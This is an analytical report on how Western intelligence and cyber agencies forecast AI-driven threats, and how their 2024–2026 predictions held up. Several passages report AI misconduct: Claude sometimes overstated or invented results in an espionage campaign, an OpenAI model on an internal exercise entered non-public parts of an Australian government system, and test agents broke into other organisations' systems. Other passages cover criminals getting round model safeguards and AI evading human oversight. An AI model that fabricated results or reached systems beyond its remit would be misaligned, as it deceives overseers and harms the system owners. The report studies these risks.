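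The NCSC based all of this on the assumption that there would be no "significant breakthrough in transformative AI", by which it meant a system with a transformative effect on society, such as artificial general intelligence. It told readers to keep the assumption under review, but it did not consider the possibility that models would improve quickly without transforming society.

### From deception to software flaws

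In May 2025 the NCSC published a second forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It thought the most significant development was highly likely to be AI that helps attackers find software flaws and write code to exploit them. In 2024 it had expected AI to give only limited help with this work, mostly to attackers who were already good at it.

When a software company publishes a fix for a flaw, attackers can learn of the flaw and race to exploit it before everyone has installed the fix. The NCSC said the time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days and would almost certainly shrink further. It judged that this was highly likely to increase the threat to critical infrastructure, especially to poorly protected industrial equipment. It also judged that AI was highly likely to help skilled attackers, who can adapt a model or build their own, find and exploit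 zero-days, which are flaws that have no fix yet.

The NCSC expected that only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations in the near term. Most other groups would almost certainly adapt commercial or freely available models. The NCSC thought it highly likely that skilled criminals would find ways round the safeguards on such models and sell the result as a service. This would help novices, though they would again be starting from a low base.

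The NCSC thought fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027, and that skilled people would still have to take part. In 2023, the government had also called full automation of hacking by 2025 "unlikely". The two forecasts cover periods of roughly similar length, and the NCSC's estimate stayed in the same probability band even though models had improved in between. However, the NCSC was writing about "advanced" attacks, which are harder to automate.

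The other forecast depended on whether and when defences improved, which officials could change. If defences improved late or not at all, there was a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027.

Many of the other judgments were unlikely to be wrong. "Almost certainly" appears in five of the six key judgments, mostly about the direction of a trend that had already begun. The NCSC also wrote that "technical surprise is likely". That is sensible for a fast-moving field, but it can't be checked without knowing what would count as a surprise.

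### Canada and Australia

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security is part of the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency. On 30 October 2024 it released its latest national assessment, the *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2025-2026*, which it said forecasts how threats may develop "in the coming years" (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2024). The assessment's main judgment on AI is that it is almost certainly lowering the barriers to entry for attackers and improving the quality, scale and precision of their work. This firm judgment about the present implies that the threat will grow, but it gives no dates for specific developments.

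The Centre followed it in January 2026 with a ransomware outlook for 2025 to 2027. The outlook found that the growth of AI had made these attacks cheaper, faster and harder to detect, according to Global News' *Ransomware is a ‘significant’ threat in Canada*.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026), issued in late October, includes a forecast about agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of steps with little human direction. It describes a campaign in which a group called Storm-0940 used such a system against hundreds of organisations. In some cases the attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Much of this activity was still conspicuous enough for good defenders to notice, but the Centre judged that it would likely become more targeted, less visible and harder to detect as the technology improved.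 The forecast has no date, but it is useful because it warns defenders that a fall in detected attacks might be bad news.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, released its seventh annual cyber threat report on 27 October 2026. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* quotes ASD's judgment that AI had been "the defining force in the cyber threat landscape" over the past year. ASD said attackers were using AI to find flaws faster and exploit them on a larger scale.

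ABC Color's *Australia alerta de una amenaza cibernética sin precedentes* (2026) reports that ASD responded to more than 1,500 incidents in the year to June 2026, over 20 per cent more than the year before, and warned organisations about possible malicious activity more than 4,400 times, an increase of almost 80 per cent. But the figures do not separate attacks that used AI from the rest. Warnings, which rose about four times as fast as incidents, can also increase because an agency gets better at detecting threats.

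### "Not years, it is months"

On 22 June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They forecast that frontier models would exceed the industry's current expectations and transform both attack and defence. They added, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

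Six officials signed it:

- Stephanie Crowe, head of ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre;
- Rajiv Gupta, head of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security;
- Catriona Robinson, head of New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre;
- Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's NCSC;
- Nick Andersen, acting director of CISA in the United States;
- David Imbordino, who leads cyber security at the US National Security Agency.

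Press accounts differ on who issued the statement. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* credits it to the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council, a forum for the bodies that supervise intelligence services, but none of the six signatories signed for that council. Scripps News called the group "spy agencies", which describes the parent organisations of five signatories but not CISA, a civilian agency.

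Reporters also made the forecast more definite than it was. Scripps News, carrying a CNN story, opened by claiming that AI models whose attacks could overwhelm government and business defences were months away. The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026) said models could outsmart current security knowledge within months. The agencies wrote of a transformation for both attackers and defenders and did not predict that defenders would lose.

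The statement's forecast is hard to interpret. "Months" could mean two or eleven. The statement does not specify which industry expectations models would exceed or what would count as a fundamental transformation. It uses the word "anticipated", which is not on the American or British probability scale. Although its timeframe is short, the forecast is less precise than the one the NCSC made a year earlier.

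The agencies' three-page statement also gave no evidence, such as figures, cases, named attackers or test results. Raphael Satter, in a report carried by Daily Maverick, called it "light on details" and noted that it mostly repeated standard advice, such as installing fixes quickly and keeping systems offline unless they need to be online. The agencies more or less conceded that the advice was standard when they wrote that their recommended actions were "not new, but are now urgent".

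*Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*, a joint statement published by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, attributed the changing risk to frontier AI's ability to find and exploit flaws "at unprecedented speed and scale". The agencies could have cited evidence for this claim. Anthropic had said in April that its Mythos models had unprecedented abilities to find software flaws, and by June the US government had restricted foreign access to the company's newest models. The statement was written for company boards, who may not want technical detail, but the agencies could have added a short annex for readers who wanted to check the claim.

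The agencies warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated in months. That warning also applies to their own work. By that standard, the NCSC's forecast to 2027 was already due for review when Horne signed the statement.

The warning gained some support four months later, when the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wrote in its October bulletin that a "long-anticipated change" was beginning to take shape. But the Centre also said that none of the techniques in the Storm-0940 campaign was new. The change was in the attackers' ability to link the techniques together and repeat them across many targets. The Five Eyes agencies never defined what they meant by a fundamental transformation, so it is unclear whether this change qualifies.

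### How the 2024 forecast turned out

The headline forecast of more and worse attacks is hard to score. According to Global News, reported ransomware incidents in Canada rose by an average of 26 per cent a year from 2021 to 2024. That growth began before ChatGPT existed, so attacks would probably have kept increasing without AI. The NCSC had suggested that more numerous, complex and damaging attacks would show that attackers were using AI effectively, but this is a poor test on its own because other causes can produce the same result.

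The judgment that more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025 fits the public evidence. The best-documented case of such use, the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, took place that year. The group behind it attacked about 30 organisations and succeeded against a few.

This case supports the NCSC's forecast that capable states would be best placed to use AI in advanced cyber operations. The NCSC was less accurate about what would hold others back. It had said that training AI on good data would remain crucial to effective use through 2025, but the group used a commercial model that Anthropic had already trained. However, the NCSC had also seen a realistic possibility that data and expertise would matter less as better models spread.

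The campaign also suggests that the NCSC underestimated how much AI would help attackers move through a victim's network. Its table forecast "minimal uplift" or none, but Claude did much of that work in the campaign. One campaign doesn't show how much AI helped the average attacker, but the forecast also covered the most capable states, and the campaign became public within the NCSC's two-year forecast period.

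The AI Security Institute estimated in December 2025, based on tests of AI models, that the length of the cyber tasks they could complete without help was doubling about every eight months, measured by the time a human expert would need. At that rate, it would grow eightfold in two years. The NCSC's assumption of no transformative breakthrough may have held, but the tests suggest that steady improvement was enough for models to reach technical stages that the NCSC had expected to stay with human experts.

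These measurements call for some caution because a model that can complete a task in a test may still fail against a real network, where defenders are watching and can respond. Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes overstated or invented results, so the human operators had to check its work.

### The 2025 forecast so far

The second forecast runs to 2027, but the NCSC did not say whether it meant the start or the end of that year. The evidence up to November 2026 is enough to score the forecast provisionally.

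| Forecast to 2027 | Probability | Evidence by November 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers exploit known flaws even sooner | Almost certain (95–100%) | Canadian officials report that defenders have hours instead of days or weeks in some cases | Well supported |
| More states and other groups get AI hacking tools | Highly likely (80–90%) | People had copied one open-source tool more than 12,000 times | Well supported |
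| Greater threat to critical infrastructure | Highly likely (80–90%) | Attackers used AI against industrial equipment in energy, water and other sectors | Supported |
| Skilled attackers get better at finding and using zero-days | Highly likely (80–90%) | Models can find serious flaws, but there is less public evidence of attackers using them for this | Plausible |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable if defences lag | Realistic possibility (40 to under 50%) | No agreed measure of vulnerability or of the lag | Cannot be scored |
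| Fully automated advanced attacks | Unlikely (25–35%) | People still choose targets and oversee attacks | Correct so far |
| Everyone has access to AI for defence | Remote chance (0–5%) | Large firms are much better equipped than small ones | Correct so far |

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) said in June that AI models could help attackers find and exploit flaws much faster. It was describing what the models make possible, and did not publish the average time between a flaw's disclosure and an attack. Even so, Satter reported that CISA, citing AI, had cut US government offices' deadline for dealing with serious flaws to three days.

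The evidence about tools and infrastructure comes mainly from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026), a November advisory. It reports months of activity from servers running one of these tools against Canadian organisations in several sectors. The Centre did not attribute the activity to anyone, and it noted that an organisation can be targeted without being breached.

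Ten days later the Canadian government disclosed unauthorised activity in its networks. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026) said the activity appeared to come from malicious actors with AI-enabled tools and that other organisations in Canada and abroad had seen similar incidents. Officials were still investigating, so the role of AI is a preliminary finding.

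The Straits Times reported that governments and companies were rushing in October 2026 to fix a serious flaw in a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, after someone found it with an OpenAI model. This is the clearest public example of AI finding a serious flaw. It shows that AI can do the work the NCSC had in mind, but not that attackers used the flaw before a fix was available. When a defender finds a flaw first, everyone is safer.

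The last row of the table depends on money as well as technology. Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney told CNN that small and medium-sized businesses would be "like sitting ducks". This is one expert's opinion, but it fits the NCSC's expectation of a divide between organisations that keep pace with AI and a large number that do not.

The forecast of full automation is the most likely to fail. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wrote in both October and November that attacks were "not yet fully autonomous", because people still choose the targets, set the objectives and oversee the operation. Machines now do more of the work in between. If an attacker gives a system a list of targets and leaves it to run, observers will disagree about whether a person is still taking part, and the NCSC gave no rule for deciding.

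An intrusion that no hostile group directed has also made the forecast harder to interpret. ABC Color reported that in June 2026 an OpenAI model on an internal exercise got into non-public parts of an Australian government system. The forecast that skilled attackers would have to stay involved assumes that there is an attacker, although this intrusion was probably not an "advanced" attack in the NCSC's sense.

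### Why forecasting is easier in cyber security

AI progress is easier to measure in hacking than in propaganda because hacking consists of tasks with clear results, such as finding an exploitable flaw or gaining access to a system. Researchers can give new models the same task every few months and plot the results. There is no comparable test for whether AI has "revolutionized" foreign propaganda, to use ODNI's word from 2024, because the effect depends on what millions of people come to believe.

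Cyber agencies also see attackers at work. They help victims, examine the damage and collect network data, so they can notice when a technique moves from testing to real use. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security estimated what share of the AI attack infrastructure it had found worldwide belonged to each of the main tools. By contrast, analysts assessing whether a terrorist group might use AI to make a chemical weapon have very few cases to study.

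Staff at cyber agencies understand the technology and can talk to the companies that build it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says it works directly with AI companies to follow the development of frontier models, including through Project Glasswing, an Anthropic initiative to help defenders use its models to secure important software. This gives an agency some warning of abilities that attackers may have in a year. It also makes the agency partly dependent on companies that benefit when governments think their models are powerful.

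Agencies also have a good reason to publish cyber forecasts, because a company that reads one can install fixes sooner, replace old systems and limit who has access to them. This probably explains the agencies' willingness to forecast better than it explains their accuracy. Faster fixes are worthwhile even if the predicted attacks never come, so an overly pessimistic warning does an agency little harm. Some exaggeration is therefore likely, especially in a call to action such as the June statement.

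Secrecy alone does not explain why cyber agencies differ from other intelligence bodies in how they forecast AI. The National Security Agency belongs to the US intelligence community, whose 2026 threat assessment did not mention AI in its cyber section. Three months later, one of the agency's directors signed a public warning that AI would transform hacking within months. Some of the same organisations will therefore make a public forecast about AI with a timeframe when the document has a practical purpose and its readers can act on it.

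Cyber agencies' forecasts are still fairly narrow. The NCSC mostly predicted how much AI would help attackers, not which tasks a frontier model would be able to complete by a given date. Both of its forecasts also start with a person or state that wants to break into something. The Australian Signals Directorate went further in October 2026, when it wrote that new threats had emerged "in recent weeks" from the unintended actions of AI agents and from model testing, but it reported these threats only after they had emerged.

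## AI in the annual reports of allied security services

Security services that pursue spies and terrorists write much less about AI than cyber agencies do. When they mention it, they usually describe it as a tool that helps people they were already investigating. Services in Canada, Australia and New Zealand have warned since 2025 that hostile states use AI to deceive the public, or will do so. The Dutch services published an analysis devoted entirely to AI in December 2024. It covers superintelligence and machines that escape human control, though only as hypothetical ideas.

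This comparison covers only those four countries. It leaves out the German, Norwegian, Swedish, Finnish, Danish and Estonian services, which also publish regular assessments and may discuss AI in them.

### Deceiving the public and frightening critics

The New Zealand Security Intelligence Service (NZSIS) gives a fuller account of AI in propaganda than its Canadian and Australian partners. *New Zealand's Security Threat Environment* (2026), which NZSIS published in August, says that some states use generative AI to control narratives, vilify opponents and undermine government institutions. AI makes such content cheap to produce, lets its makers tailor it to a reader's interests or grievances, helps them spread it in bulk, and hides its origin. NZSIS thinks New Zealanders will mostly not know whether AI-generated content came from abroad or reflects somebody's sincere beliefs.

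NZSIS did not name a state or describe a particular campaign in this passage, although elsewhere it names China as the only country it has detected spying on New Zealand at scale. ODNI gave more detail in its September 2024 election update, listing what Russia, Iran and China had each made with AI.

The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) does name an adversary, Russia. In its public report on 2025, CSIS (2026) wrote that people linked to the Russian state hide behind networks of proxies, some of which use AI to produce their own versions of the Kremlin's messages. Russia aims to weaken Canadian support for Ukraine. CSIS gave no example of the AI content and did not estimate its effect. Its section on the April 2025 federal election does not mention AI. A panel that monitored the election found that no incident had materially affected Canadians' ability to hold a free and fair vote.

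CSIS also lists "targeted deepfakes" as a tactic of transnational repression, alongside hacking, online defamation and the publication of private information. Unlike the election fakes of 2024, which had to persuade an electorate, these are meant to silence one person.

A case from July 2025 shows how little such an attacker needs. A hacking group that security companies link to Iranian intelligence published the photos, driving licence and passport details of a Canadian resident connected with Iran International, a television channel critical of Tehran. Within days the victim began to receive hundreds of violent threats, and the authorities in Iran harassed the victim's family. CSIS does not mention AI in its account of the case, but a fake recording could do similar damage even if it reached only a few relatives or an employer. Foreign propagandists' struggle to find an audience for AI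 content in 2024 would therefore hardly matter here.

Mike Burgess, the head of the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), made a broader prediction in his February 2025 speech, *ASIO Annual Threat Assessment 2025*. He said AI would enable disinformation and deepfakes that promote false narratives and erode trust in institutions (Burgess, 2025). He named no country and gave no example, so the prediction is hard to check.

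### Spying with AI and stealing AI research

Burgess also expected AI to help foreign spies. He mentioned it alongside the growing amount of personal data online, which foreign intelligence services can collect and analyse. Without AI, a service gains little from millions of records if it has too few analysts to read them.

CSIS reports that in 2025 China's intelligence services started posting job advertisements through cover companies on a growing number of recruitment sites. Canadians who apply are unknowingly sending their details to a foreign intelligence service. Most of them have no access to government secrets, but CSIS warns that their applications could help China find close contacts who do. CSIS does not claim that China sorts the applications with AI, though language models are well suited to that task.

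The services wrote less about the theft of AI itself. CSIS lists AI with quantum computing and biotechnology among the sensitive technologies whose loss would weaken Canada's economy and strengthen its adversaries. CSIS reviews federal research funding for security concerns and screened 1,106 notifications of foreign investment in 2025. That figure covers every kind of technology, so readers cannot tell from it how often AI was the target.

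In a September 2025 alert, CSIS described one way technology leaves Canada. Organisations close to the Chinese government hold competitions abroad where start-ups pitch their projects for money or trips to China. Entrants may have to disclose patents, business strategies and personal data. In 2024 a Chinese city government held such competitions in countries including Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, and pressed the winners to set up a business in the city. Every project had to fit one of seven technologies the city wanted, including semiconductors. AI is not among those CSIS names, but AI start-ups could lose their work in the same way.

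A case from Australia may come closer to the theft of AI secrets. *The changing Australian threat landscape* (Gunaratna, 2026) reproduces a June 2026 speech in which Burgess described a foreign spy who posed as a consultant and approached an Australian official online. The spy paid for two reports on Australia's relations with its Pacific neighbours, then offered money for inside information on AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. She was interested in, among other things, the technology in the partnership's second part, which includes AI and autonomous systems. The official became suspicious and reported the contact, and ASIO officers later used the official's phone to call the spy and tell her to stop. Burgess did not mention AI in this story, so it was at most one of several subjects the spy was interested in.

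Neither CSIS nor Burgess discusses the theft of a trained frontier model, which would spare a foreign state the cost of developing its own. American companies build most of these models, so allied services may see protecting them as the US government's job. But the companies also run models in data centres in allied countries, where the domestic security service would be responsible for catching a thief.

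### Extremist propaganda and attack planning

NZSIS is most specific about terrorism. It wrote that Islamic State supporters have used generative AI to create propaganda and translate it into several languages, and that white supremacists have used it to translate and modernise old recordings of Adolf Hitler for a younger audience. The Dutch services had suggested in their 2024 analysis that deepfakes could have educational value by bringing historical figures back to life, which is much the same technique these white supremacists use to recruit.

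NZSIS judged that New Zealanders were accessing this material and that it was "a factor in the radicalisation of some individuals". This claim is stronger than any ODNI made about AI and voters, because it connects AI content to an effect on people. A security service is well placed to make such a claim, since its officers can examine what a suspect watched and when. But NZSIS gave no number and described no case in this passage. Hitler's speeches were radicalising people long before anyone could generate new versions, so it is unclear how much AI adds beyond putting them in a more accessible language and improving the recording.

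Burgess told his audience in 2025 that, if technology continued on its current path, "AI-fuelled algorithms" would make it easier for extremist content to find vulnerable adolescents. He meant the systems that choose what a user sees next, which are older than ChatGPT and work differently from it. Such a system may promote whatever keeps a teenager watching, even if nobody at the company that runs it wants the teenager to become a terrorist. This is a rare example in these documents of AI causing harm that its operator did not intend, though it is not autonomy risk, because the system does the job its operator gave it.

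The evidence that minors are a growing concern is better than the evidence that AI is responsible. The median age at which ASIO first investigated the minors in its caseload was 15. CSIS reports that nearly one in ten of its terrorism investigations includes someone under 18. Canada arrested five minors in 2023, two in 2024 and four in 2025, which shows no clear trend. Neither service compared young people who had seen AI-recommended material with those who had not.

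Neither Burgess nor CSIS describes anyone who used AI to plan an attack. Burgess's cases from 2026 include a 17-year-old with a bomb-making manual and a 20-year-old with a detailed written plan. An extremist might consult a chatbot for bomb-making instructions or help with a plan, but Burgess did not say that either of these two had done so.

### Weapons and war

The United States and the United Kingdom have both publicly linked AI to chemical weapons, but the Canadian and Australian documents do not make this link. CSIS's section on how hostile states illegally buy Canadian technology for weapons programmes, including chemical and biological ones, does not mention AI. Burgess did not discuss chemical or biological weapons in either speech.

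The cases these services work on may explain the omission. Burgess said in 2026 that radicalised individuals were moving to "low-capability attacks with little or no warning". NZSIS expects the most likely terrorist attack in New Zealand to involve one person with an easily accessible weapon. Officers who work on knife attacks, arson and home-made bombs will see few signs that AI is helping anyone make a toxin. Although their experience is a good guide to the next attack, it is a poor basis for judging the risk of a rare attack with thousands of victims, which might be the first of its kind.

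NZSIS wrote that generative AI has made 3D printing and drones more sophisticated and easier to use, and that hostile actors could exploit them before the government can update its laws. It did not specify how, but people already use 3D printers to make gun parts, so an AI tool that helps a beginner produce or correct a design would be an obvious concern.

Only the Dutch analysis covers military use in any depth. The General Intelligence and Security Service (AIVD), the Military Intelligence and Security Service (MIVD) and the National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security (NCTV) jointly wrote *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* ("Amplified threats in a world full of artificial intelligence", 2024). They report that states are building AI into autonomous weapons and into models that help choose strategies for attack and defence, and they judge that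 this already strengthens existing threats to Dutch and allied territory.

The Dutch services say that other countries' use of AI increases the danger to the Netherlands, which is clearer than ODNI's 2026 remark about AI in targeting.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

The Dutch services treat dependence on large technology companies, and on the countries that supply AI, as an economic security issue. CSIS raises a similar concern about Canada's reliance on China and other states for critical minerals, but does not apply the same reasoning to AI.

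According to the Dutch analysis, the dependence arose after 2014. Until then, most of the important machine-learning models came from universities, but companies took the lead because modern systems require huge amounts of data, computing power and money. Users also have to trust these companies with whatever they type, since the companies store it. In early 2023 a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. Apple and Samsung were among the companies that banned their staff from using such tools, for fear of leaking sensitive information.

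Chinese companies offer an alternative with models that anyone can use, but they have to comply with China's strict internet censorship. The Dutch government tried to create another option in November 2023, when it set aside €13.5 million for GPT-NL, a Dutch language model for universities, researchers and public bodies. That is far too little to compete with the leading American models, so GPT-NL could reduce the country's dependence only for certain uses.

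Dependence on a foreign supplier can cause harm even if nobody attacks. The supplier might raise its prices or withdraw a product, or its government might stop it from serving foreign customers. By June 2026 the US government had restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, a step that had seemed unlikely in 2024.

### What the Dutch services think AI might become

The central judgment of the AIVD, MIVD and NCTV is that AI is likely to amplify nearly all existing threats to the Netherlands. They reason that malicious people now need less technical knowledge, time and money to do the same things, and can do them more convincingly. This makes hackers, spies, terrorists and criminals more dangerous, though their aims stay the same.

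The services give two different probabilities for this judgment. In the introduction, they write that AI will "likely" amplify nearly all existing threats. In the heading of their conclusion, they write "very likely" but drop "nearly all". Both can be correct, because it is easier to be confident that AI will make threats worse in general than that it will affect almost every one of them. A reader who sees only one of the two statements could still misjudge how sure the services are.

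The structure of the analysis is unusual for a security service. The authors organise it by what the country wants to protect:

- its territory
- its people's physical safety
- its economy
- its environment
- social and political stability
- the international legal order

Unlike ODNI's usual layout, this framework can include harm that no adversary causes. The services use it to cover discriminatory decisions by AI systems and AI's effect on how people get their news.

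The services also expect AI to keep getting more capable, because the causes of its recent progress seem unlikely to stop soon. They attribute that progress to scientific breakthroughs in deep learning (a technique that finds complex patterns in data), faster computers, and the large amount of good data that people create online.

The services do not predict any specific ability or give a date for one, but they state their reasons, so readers can see what would weaken the forecast. One possible obstacle they mention is that AI-written text is filling the internet, and models generally get worse when developers train them on model output. The services also expect AI to take decades to mature and find its full place in society. They do not separate the technology's progress from society's adoption of it, though decades could be right for adoption and much too slow for the technology.

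The most unusual passage is about AI that does not yet exist. The services define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can understand and simulate every human intellectual skill, and superintelligence as AI that is smarter than people and works in ways they can no longer properly interpret. They define the "technological singularity" as the moment when AI becomes able to create even more intelligent AI by itself and breaks free of human control, which is close to the meaning of loss of control. But they call this scenario hypothetical and report that most experts consider it an open question whether AGI will ever exist.

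Parts of this passage are outdated. The services wrote that current AI always focuses on one skill, such as recognising images or speech. That was already doubtful in 2024, and on the next page they describe models that work with text, computer code, sound and images at once. They also questioned whether a language model could have truly new ideas, but AI systems have since produced original results in mathematics.

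In the introduction, the services state that AI will certainly not mean the end of humanity. They present this as a correction to extreme views and give no argument for it there. Their certainty is odd, because they describe the technology as partly unpredictable and say only "likely" about hackers and spies, whom they have watched for decades. "Very unlikely" would have reassured the public almost as well and been easier to defend.

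The analysis also contradicts itself about where the danger comes from. The services say the technology itself does not threaten national security, because the danger lies in how people use it and what they intend. For example, people can use ChatGPT to summarise a long research report or to write fraudulent emails. Yet the services also call it a serious and possibly dangerous shortcoming that people do not understand how modern language models reach their predictions and decisions. Developers understand less and less of how their models work as the models get larger. If that is dangerous, it is dangerous even when users mean well. In October 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate reported threats from the unintended actions of AI agents, which fits the second view better.

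### The documents side by side

The table puts the same four questions to each country's documents. The New Zealand row covers only the technology section of the 2026 assessment.

| Document | Capability growth | Misuse | Autonomy | Probability or date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: report on 2025 | No | Russian disinformation; deepfakes against critics | No | None for AI |
| Australia: speech, February 2025 | In general terms: technology speeds up almost every trend | Espionage, disinformation and deepfakes | No: only algorithms that promote extremist content | Outlook to 2030, with no probability for AI |
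| Australia: speech, June 2026 | No | No | No | None |
| New Zealand: technology section, 2026 | In part: AI will get better at tailoring content | Propaganda by states and extremists; drones and 3D printing | No | None |
| Netherlands: AI analysis, December 2024 | In general terms: increasingly powerful systems | States, hackers, terrorists, extremists and criminals | Only as a hypothetical future | "Likely" to amplify threats; decades until AI matures |
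| Netherlands: annual reports on 2025 | Not compared | Not compared | Not compared | Not compared |
| Germany, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Estonia | Not compared | Not compared | Not compared | Not compared |

The June 2026 speech is the only document in the table that does not discuss AI as a threat. Burgess mentioned AI once, when he said ASIO was "aggressively adopting" new tools. The official notice, the National Intelligence Community's *Director-General of Security Annual Threat Assessment 2026* (2026), lists the speech's subjects as terrorism, sabotage, espionage and foreign interference.

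### Why the documents differ

The agencies' legal mandates are part of the explanation. Australian law empowers ASIO to investigate seven kinds of threat, including espionage, sabotage, politically motivated violence and serious threats to border integrity. Canadian law gives CSIS a similar list. Every item on both lists describes something that people or governments do. It is unclear whether any item covers an AI agent entering a government network without instructions from anyone, as an OpenAI model did in Australia in June 2026.

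CSIS can collect information abroad about threats to Canada's security, but it can gather intelligence on the wider military and economic capabilities of foreign states only from inside Canada, when it assists the foreign or defence minister. It would therefore have difficulty producing its own assessment of how fast China's AI industry is advancing, even if it wanted to publish one.

But the law does not fully explain the difference. AIVD (2026) describes its task much as ASIO would, as protecting the country and its democratic legal order against domestic and foreign threats. Yet it co-wrote a paper on discriminatory algorithms and superintelligence. It did so with a military service and a national coordinator, whose combined responsibilities are much wider than those of any one domestic service.

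The services' choice of examples depends partly on their countries' adversaries. Canada names China, India, Russia, Iran and Pakistan as the main states that interfere in its affairs or spy on it. Several of them pursue critics who have moved abroad, which helps explain why the Canadian report presents deepfakes as a tool of intimidation. In its annual report on 2025, MIVD calls Russia the greatest and most direct threat, which fits the Dutch analysis's attention to warfare. New Zealand has had no high-harm attacks by foreign proxies of the kind seen in other Western countries, and its service concentrates on what people read and watch online.

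How much a document says about AI probably depends most on its style. ASIO's 2025 and 2026 speeches are a good test, because Burgess gave both, 16 months apart, under the same list of legal powers. In 2025 he declassified parts of an outlook to 2030 by ASIO's Futures Team, which studies long-term trends, and named AI three times as a source of danger. In 2026, six months after gunmen killed 15 people at a Jewish celebration on Bondi Beach, he focused on the terrorism threat and the cases ASIO had handled in a single week.

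ASIO had not necessarily become less worried about AI. Burgess said that the threat environment he had predicted for the end of the decade had already arrived, and that technology was still advancing. Four months later the Australian Signals Directorate called AI the defining force in cyber threats. Burgess may have been content to leave the subject to that agency.

Burgess also had several audiences to consider. The Strategist's *Many, varied audiences for ASIO's Annual Threat Assessment* (2026) argues that he uses the speech to warn Australia's enemies as well as to inform the public. It notes that ASIO's heads rarely spoke outside closed briefings before 2020. The story of the spy who answered a phone call from ASIO serves both purposes, but a forecast about AI models would not deter anyone.

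CSIS's report has a different purpose from the others, since much of it accounts for how the service uses its powers and money, with figures on warrants, security screening, complaints and staff. It contains only a few sentences on AI in more than 40 pages, but the service is more interested in the subject than this suggests. CSIS was the client for a University of British Columbia study, *Understanding National Security Threats Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Xu, Qereshniku and colleagues, 2023), which covered AI-enabled threats to Canada, the operational problems that the service's governing law creates, and the effects on Canadians' rights. The study's conclusions are not CSIS's own, but they were written for a service that was seeking detailed advice on AI soon after ChatGPT's release.

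NZSIS aims to help ordinary people recognise threats, which may be why it explains propaganda so concretely. It has covered technology since its first public assessment, *New Zealand's Security Threat Environment 2023*, which has a chapter on technological innovation. In the 2025 edition, it wrote that recent advances in AI have had a "particularly outsized impact" on the threats facing the country.

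A year later, NZSIS (2026) listed generative AI among several "emerging areas of focus" when it announced the new edition. The head of the service also wrote in the foreword that AI was making violent extremist narratives worse. Yet none of the six key assessments at the front of the document mentions AI, so a reader who stopped there would not learn that NZSIS considers it a factor in the radicalisation of New Zealanders.

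## What the assessments say about AI acting outside human control

Intelligence agencies have published so little about AI that acts without instructions that the main passages would fit on one page. In 2019 the US assessment briefly warned of unexpected results when advanced AI systems interact, and in 2024 the Dutch services discussed machines escaping control as a hypothetical. The other important passages are a 2021 list of existential risks, a 2025 speech by the head of MI5, and a few lines in the 2026 US assessment and the testimony about it. All of these came before the summer of 2026, when companies discovered that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' systems.

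### "Runaway AI" in 2021

The oldest of the three assessments, *Global Trends 2040*, has the strongest wording. The National Intelligence Council published it in April 2021, as part of a series of long-range reports issued about every four years since 1997 for the start of a presidential term. The council's Strategic Futures Group led the work. In a short passage on existential risks, which it described as threats that could damage life on a global scale, the council named "runaway AI" alongside engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war.

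The council called such events "low-probability, high-impact" and said they were hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for. It thought governments could still become more resilient by identifying the risks early.

"Low-probability" isn't a term on the American scale, where it could mean anything from "remote" to "unlikely", or from 1 to 45 per cent. The council also applied it to the whole list at once. Nuclear war and runaway AI probably aren't equally likely, but a reader cannot tell which the council considered more likely. The council also didn't define "runaway" or explain how an AI system could come to threaten life on that scale. None of the five scenarios for 2040 at the end of the report is about AI escaping human control, and the most catastrophic starts with a global food crisis.

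*Global Trends* also carries less authority than the Annual Threat Assessment. The council presented it as its own perspective and said it was not the coordinated view of the intelligence community. That view appeared the same month in the 2021 Annual Threat Assessment, which did not discuss AI acting without instructions. Part of the reason may be that *Global Trends* looked 20 years ahead, while the assessment focused on the near future. But the same council worked on both, so its analysts had heard of the risk when they wrote the assessment.

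Gabbard closed the Strategic Futures Group in the August 2025 reorganisation that also broke up the Foreign Malign Influence Center. Her office said the group's draft of the next *Global Trends* had violated professional standards of analysis to promote a political agenda at odds with the president's priorities. ODNI has not published the draft, so outsiders can't judge whether this was fair or whether the draft contained anything new about AI. The closure ended the main US intelligence publication that looked two decades ahead, just as many AI researchers were beginning to think the important developments might come within a few years.

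### What MI5 promised in October 2025

Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, treated the subject more carefully in his annual speech on 16 October 2025, published as *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (McCallum, 2025). He left AI until almost the end and introduced it as "one last risk I can't ignore". He first described its misuse by would-be terrorists, who were trying to use it for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance, and by states, which were using it to manipulate elections and sharpen their cyber attacks.

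He then said that MI5 also needed to "scope out the next frontier", by which he meant possible future risks from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". This clearly describes autonomy risk, and he treated it separately from misuse. ODNI has rarely made that distinction.

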